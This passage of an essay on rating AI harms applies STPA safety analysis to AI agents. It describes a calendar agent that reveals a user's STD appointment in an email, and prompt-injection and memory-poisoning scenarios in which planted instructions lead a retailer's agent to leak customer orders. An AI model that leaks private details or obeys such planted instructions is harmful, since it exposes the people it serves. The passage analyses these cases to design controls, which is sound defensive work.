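FIPS 199 has only three levels and leaves each agency to choose among them. Two recent projects try to make grading more rigorous, one using incident data and the other using moral philosophy.

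*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) uses 816 annotations that experts made in March and April 2024 of incidents in the AIAAIC Repository. Each annotation records a type of harm and a group that suffered it. The team argues that people can agree that one harm is worse than another without agreeing on how much worse, so the method needs only a ranking. In the experiment, the team ranked the nine affected groups from artists (1) to the general public (9), with users at 6, vulnerable groups at 7 and government at 8.

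They define a score for each type of harm as the area under a curve, which simplifies to:

> AIH = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) ÷ number of groups

Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, ahead of physical and psychological harm (both 0.73). Financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51. With nine groups, 0.85 means an average rank of about 8.2, so the victims were mostly governments and the general public, the two groups the team had ranked highest.

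Vei and colleagues misleadingly describe the score as a measure of how concentrated severe harm is. A harm that fell only on artists would be as concentrated as possible, yet it would get the lowest possible score, 0.06. The score also doesn't reflect how badly anyone was hurt, so a user with a bruise counts the same as a user who died.

The team tested the scores in three ways. Swapping neighbouring groups in the ranking up to five times hardly changed the order of the harms (rank correlations were at least 0.97). Deleting up to 80% of the annotations at random left the highest and lowest categories in place. But when the team allowed any ranking of the groups, the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86, so the published 0.85 is almost the highest this category could get.

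The first two tests show that the result doesn't depend on a few labels or small disagreements. They can't show that harm to the general public is worse than harm to vulnerable people, because that is a value judgement. Vei and colleagues call their ranking illustrative and invite users to replace it. Quoting the 0.85 without the ranking it depends on would be a mistake, but the method does require an organisation to write its ranking down.

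Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, take the philosophical route. Their taxonomy, from Kent State University, has 66 harms in 11 categories, which they compared with 11 ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and rights-based ethics. They report three tests:

- They mapped the harms from more than 1,500 AIAAIC incidents to the taxonomy.
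- They removed each category in turn and asked whether the others could still express its harms without losing moral meaning. In every case they decided that the others could not.
- They tried the taxonomy on the future harms in 16 works of science fiction.

These tests measure coverage, and the researchers judged the results themselves. The claim that the categories don't overlap is doubtful, because fraud appears under both corporate and personal financial harm, and the retailer's leak could go under either "surveillance and privacy" or "loss of social privacy".

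The most useful part for security ranks the categories by how hard they are to undo. Environmental harm ranks as the hardest and personal financial harm as the easiest, because compensation or a new job can often repair financial harm. Reputational and identity harm, which includes lost privacy, is fifth of the 11. This gives the retailer a reason to prevent leaks rather than plan to make up for them, since nobody can make the former partner forget an address. Khan and Prithula also estimate how long each harm lasts, but the notes in that table seem to be in the wrong rows. For instance, the note next to infrastructure damage is about data breaches.

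### Working backwards with STPA

Grading can justify a budget, but safety engineers use other methods, which start from a loss, to find out what to buy. One that researchers now apply to AI is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which comes from fields such as aviation. Older methods such as fault trees trace an accident to a part that broke. STPA also looks for accidents in which every part worked as intended but the combination was dangerous, as happened with the retailer's lookup tool.

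*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sets out the main steps. With the constraints included, they go like this:

1. Identify the losses, which are outcomes that the people involved find unacceptable.
2. Identify the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Turning a hazard around gives a first constraint, meaning a state that the system must not enter.
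3. Draw the control structure. This shows who or what can act on each part of the system, and what feedback they get.
4. Look for unsafe control actions, which are actions that would create a hazard in some circumstances.
5. Write causal scenarios, also called loss scenarios, that explain why each unsafe action might happen.
6. Turn the results into constraints specific enough to build and test.

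*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist for the fourth step. The analyst asks what would happen if each action were absent, incorrect, badly timed, out of sequence, too long or cut short.

The security variant, STPA-Sec, keeps the same structure but includes deliberate interference among the causes. The analyst asks both how the agent could open the wrong record by mistake and how someone could make it do so. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes a suitable attacker for this step, an outsider who knows which tools an agent has and reaches it through emails or web pages. The defender can't control that content or predict its wording, but can control the agent's design and inspect each tool call before it runs.

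### A calendar agent that reveals too much

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an AI agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent can list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to the colleague, even though nobody has attacked the system.

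The team first lists everyone affected and what they value, then inverts each value to get a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is the leakage of private information. Colleagues value prompt notice, so another is a late update. Next, the team asks which behaviours could cause these losses, decides which losses matter enough to address, and writes requirements. The last step is to turn each requirement into a rule that software can enforce:

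- Event details are private to people who are not attending that event, and no email may contain details that are private to its recipient.
- After every change to an event, the agent must immediately email each attendee once.

The first rule keeps the appointment's title out of the email because the colleague isn't attending, whether the title is "STD treatment" or "haircut". The rule therefore doesn't require a model to recognise that a medical appointment is sensitive. A filter that looks for sensitive words would rely on an uncertain judgement about each title.

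Doshi and colleagues propose enforcing such rules outside the agent by intercepting every tool call. The rules would always block some data flows, require some and allow some, and the user would have to confirm the rest. The researchers tested the idea in Alloy, a language for checking logical models of software. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences of steps that leaked private data. With the rules, it checked every sequence up to a set length and found no leaks, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people.

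This is a stronger result than a low failure rate in tests, but it applies to a model of the system. The team has not yet built the software that would intercept real tool calls. The guarantee also depends on correct labels for which data is private and which tools can send it out, and the Model Context Protocol doesn't currently require such labels.

### The customer-service agent, step by step

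The same method works on the retailer's agent.

**Loss.** Someone who shouldn't have a customer's personal data gets it, and may use it to hurt the customer.

The hazard is that a customer's order details are available in a conversation with someone else. The first constraint reverses this hazard by requiring the system to keep each customer's details out of everyone else's conversations. If details do get into the wrong conversation, a second constraint requires the system to stop the reply before it is sent, because a review half an hour later would be too late.

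**Control structure.** The agent controls the lookup tool and outgoing mail. The database team controls what the lookup tool will return, and the email team controls where the agent can send messages. Drawing this structure shows that the agent's only feedback about who is writing is the message itself, which the sender controls.

**Unsafe control actions and scenarios.** The checklist yields several unsafe actions. The table follows two of them.

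| Unsafe action | Accidental scenario | Adversarial scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A. The agent opens an order that doesn't belong to the person writing | Two customers share a name, and the agent opens the more recent order | The former partner's email contains an instruction to find the customer's latest order |
| B. The agent sends order details to someone other than the customer | The customer copies a neighbour into a question about a parcel, and the agent replies to everyone | A stranger gets the agent to save a note that delivery updates should also go to the stranger's address. The customer writes a week later, and the agent follows the note |

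In both scenarios for B, the agent opens the right order for the right customer, so a better lookup tool would not prevent either scenario.

**Control for A.** The lookup tool takes the account number from the customer's login, never from the agent, and returns only orders on that account. Anyone who writes without logging in receives a login link. The database team owns this control.

To test the tool, the team creates fake customers with identical names and sends 300 requests that could mix them up, then 300 messages with planted instructions. The tool passes if it never returns an order from another account and also finds the right order in 300 ordinary requests. Without the second condition, a tool that was switched off would pass. If none of the 300 name mix-ups causes a leak, the true failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by a common rule of thumb (3 ÷ 300). That figure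 doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker can look for a case the testers missed. The tool ignores the agent's choice of account, so the wording of the message shouldn't matter, and testers looking for attacks should spend most of their time on the login.

**Control for B.** Once the agent has opened an order, the mail server lets it send messages from that conversation only to the email address on the account. The same restriction applies to any notes the agent saves from the conversation. The email team owns this control and tests it with a fake order that contains a made-up street name. If the street name appears in any mailbox except the fake customer's, the control has failed.

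This control checks only where the message is going, so unlike an output filter, it doesn't need to recognise an address in the text. The saved notes are harder to protect. *SPA* (2026) treats prompt injection in agents with lasting memory as a problem of information flow between separate requests, and proposes that stored data keep its confidentiality and integrity labels from one request to the next. Its tests also show a trade-off between strong enforcement and usefulness. The retailer would face the same trade-off, because a customer could no longer ask the agent to send delivery details to a relative. The retailer could let logged-in customers approve an extra recipient, though people who see too many approval requests tend to accept them without reading.

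Another person at the retailer must own the policy behind these controls. If the customer and the former partner once shared a household account, both controls would allow the leak, because the order belongs to that account. The policy owner must decide whether members of a household can see each other's orders and how a member can leave the account. Carlucci and colleagues found the same kind of gap in public documents from AI developers, which describe four controls that enforce a policy but not who writes it.

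Starting from the label "loss of privacy", each step adds something that the label lacks:

| Step | What it adds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and hazard | Who loses what, and the state to prevent | One customer's details in another person's conversation |
| Control structure | Who can act, and on what information | The agent knows the sender only from the email |
| Unsafe control action | The decision that goes wrong | Opening the wrong order; writing to the wrong person |
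| Causal scenario | The mechanism | Shared names, planted instructions, a reply to everyone, a saved note |
| Constraint | A rule that someone can build, test and own | Orders only from the logged-in account; mail only to its address |

The causal scenarios link each harm to controls, which a harm category does not do. Safety and security teams can also work on them together. The accidental and adversarial scenarios for A have different causes but lead to the same unsafe action, and one control stops both.

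### Cost and imagination

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls methods like STPA rigorous but labour-intensive, and the number of scenarios grows quickly. If the retailer's agent had five tools, six checklist questions for each would make 30. If half of those questions revealed an unsafe action, and each action had two accidental and two adversarial scenarios, the team would have 60 scenarios to write and review. A small shop is unlikely to do this for a chatbot, and may be better off with a published table of controls.

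*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that language models were effective at going through the checklist systematically. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to a tool that helps with safety analysis and found hazards in the tool itself, such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report emailed with known errors still in it.

STPA also doesn't rank its scenarios. In the invented example of 100 exposures, the engineer needed to know how often each mechanism occurred, and STPA doesn't supply that. Teams still need incident data, tests or a severity rating to decide which of the 60 scenarios to deal with first.

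A more basic objection is that analysts can only write down the scenarios they think of. The four above don't include a former partner who knows the customer's password and logs in. Both controls would let this person through. A second proof of identity would help, unless the customer and the former partner still share a phone. The control structure also leaves out the model's training data, so the analysis would never find an address that the model had memorised.

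Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which they say are meant to make judgements open to inspection rather than remove them. This defence is fair up to a point. A reviewer can question the retailer's diagram more easily than an engineer's hunch, but still has to think to ask where the training data is.

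The objection is weaker for the details of an attack. The database team doesn't have to imagine every way to word a planted instruction, because the lookup tool rejects all of them. Analysts need imagination mostly for drawing the boundary and listing the actions. They can at least check a harm list for losses they forgot.

### Harms with no system to secure

STPA needs a system with a boundary and someone inside it who can act. Carlucci and colleagues limited their analysis to losses suffered by the AI developer, although they acknowledge that this seems to understate the stakes. They argue that including society's losses would blur the boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on.

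Some of the harms on AI risk lists appear only across society as a whole. If thousands of companies each automate a few jobs, many people may lose their income, but no company's system has entered a forbidden state. Each agent does what its owner bought it to do, with its confidentiality, integrity and availability intact. There is no intruder to keep out, and forbidding the agent to replace any work would defeat its purpose.

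A polluted information environment, in which people no longer know which texts and images to trust, is similar. One AI-written product review does almost no damage, but ten million might make reviews worthless. Khan and Prithula call this kind of property a "meta-harm", and their examples include harms that are minor individually but severe at scale, and harms that take a generation to appear. A control that inspects one output at a time has little to detect. Security teams can help a little, for example by blocking networks of fake accounts or protecting the keys used to prove where a photograph came from, but these measures would not stop honest companies from publishing more text than anyone can check.

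STPA allows a larger system boundary, with legislators and regulators as the controllers, and this can give sensible results for a single workplace. Suppose the loss is that call-centre staff lose their income without warning. An unsafe action would be for managers to switch on the agent before consulting the staff, and a constraint could require three months' notice and an offer of retraining. Someone could be responsible for that rule and check whether the company followed it. But that mitigation belongs to managers, unions and lawmakers, and the security team would have no part in it.

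AI Harmonics ranks political and economic harm highest for severity, but much of that harm is the kind that security controls can do least about. A company that divided its security budget according to those scores could spend heavily on problems its security team can't solve and leave the lookup tool unchanged.
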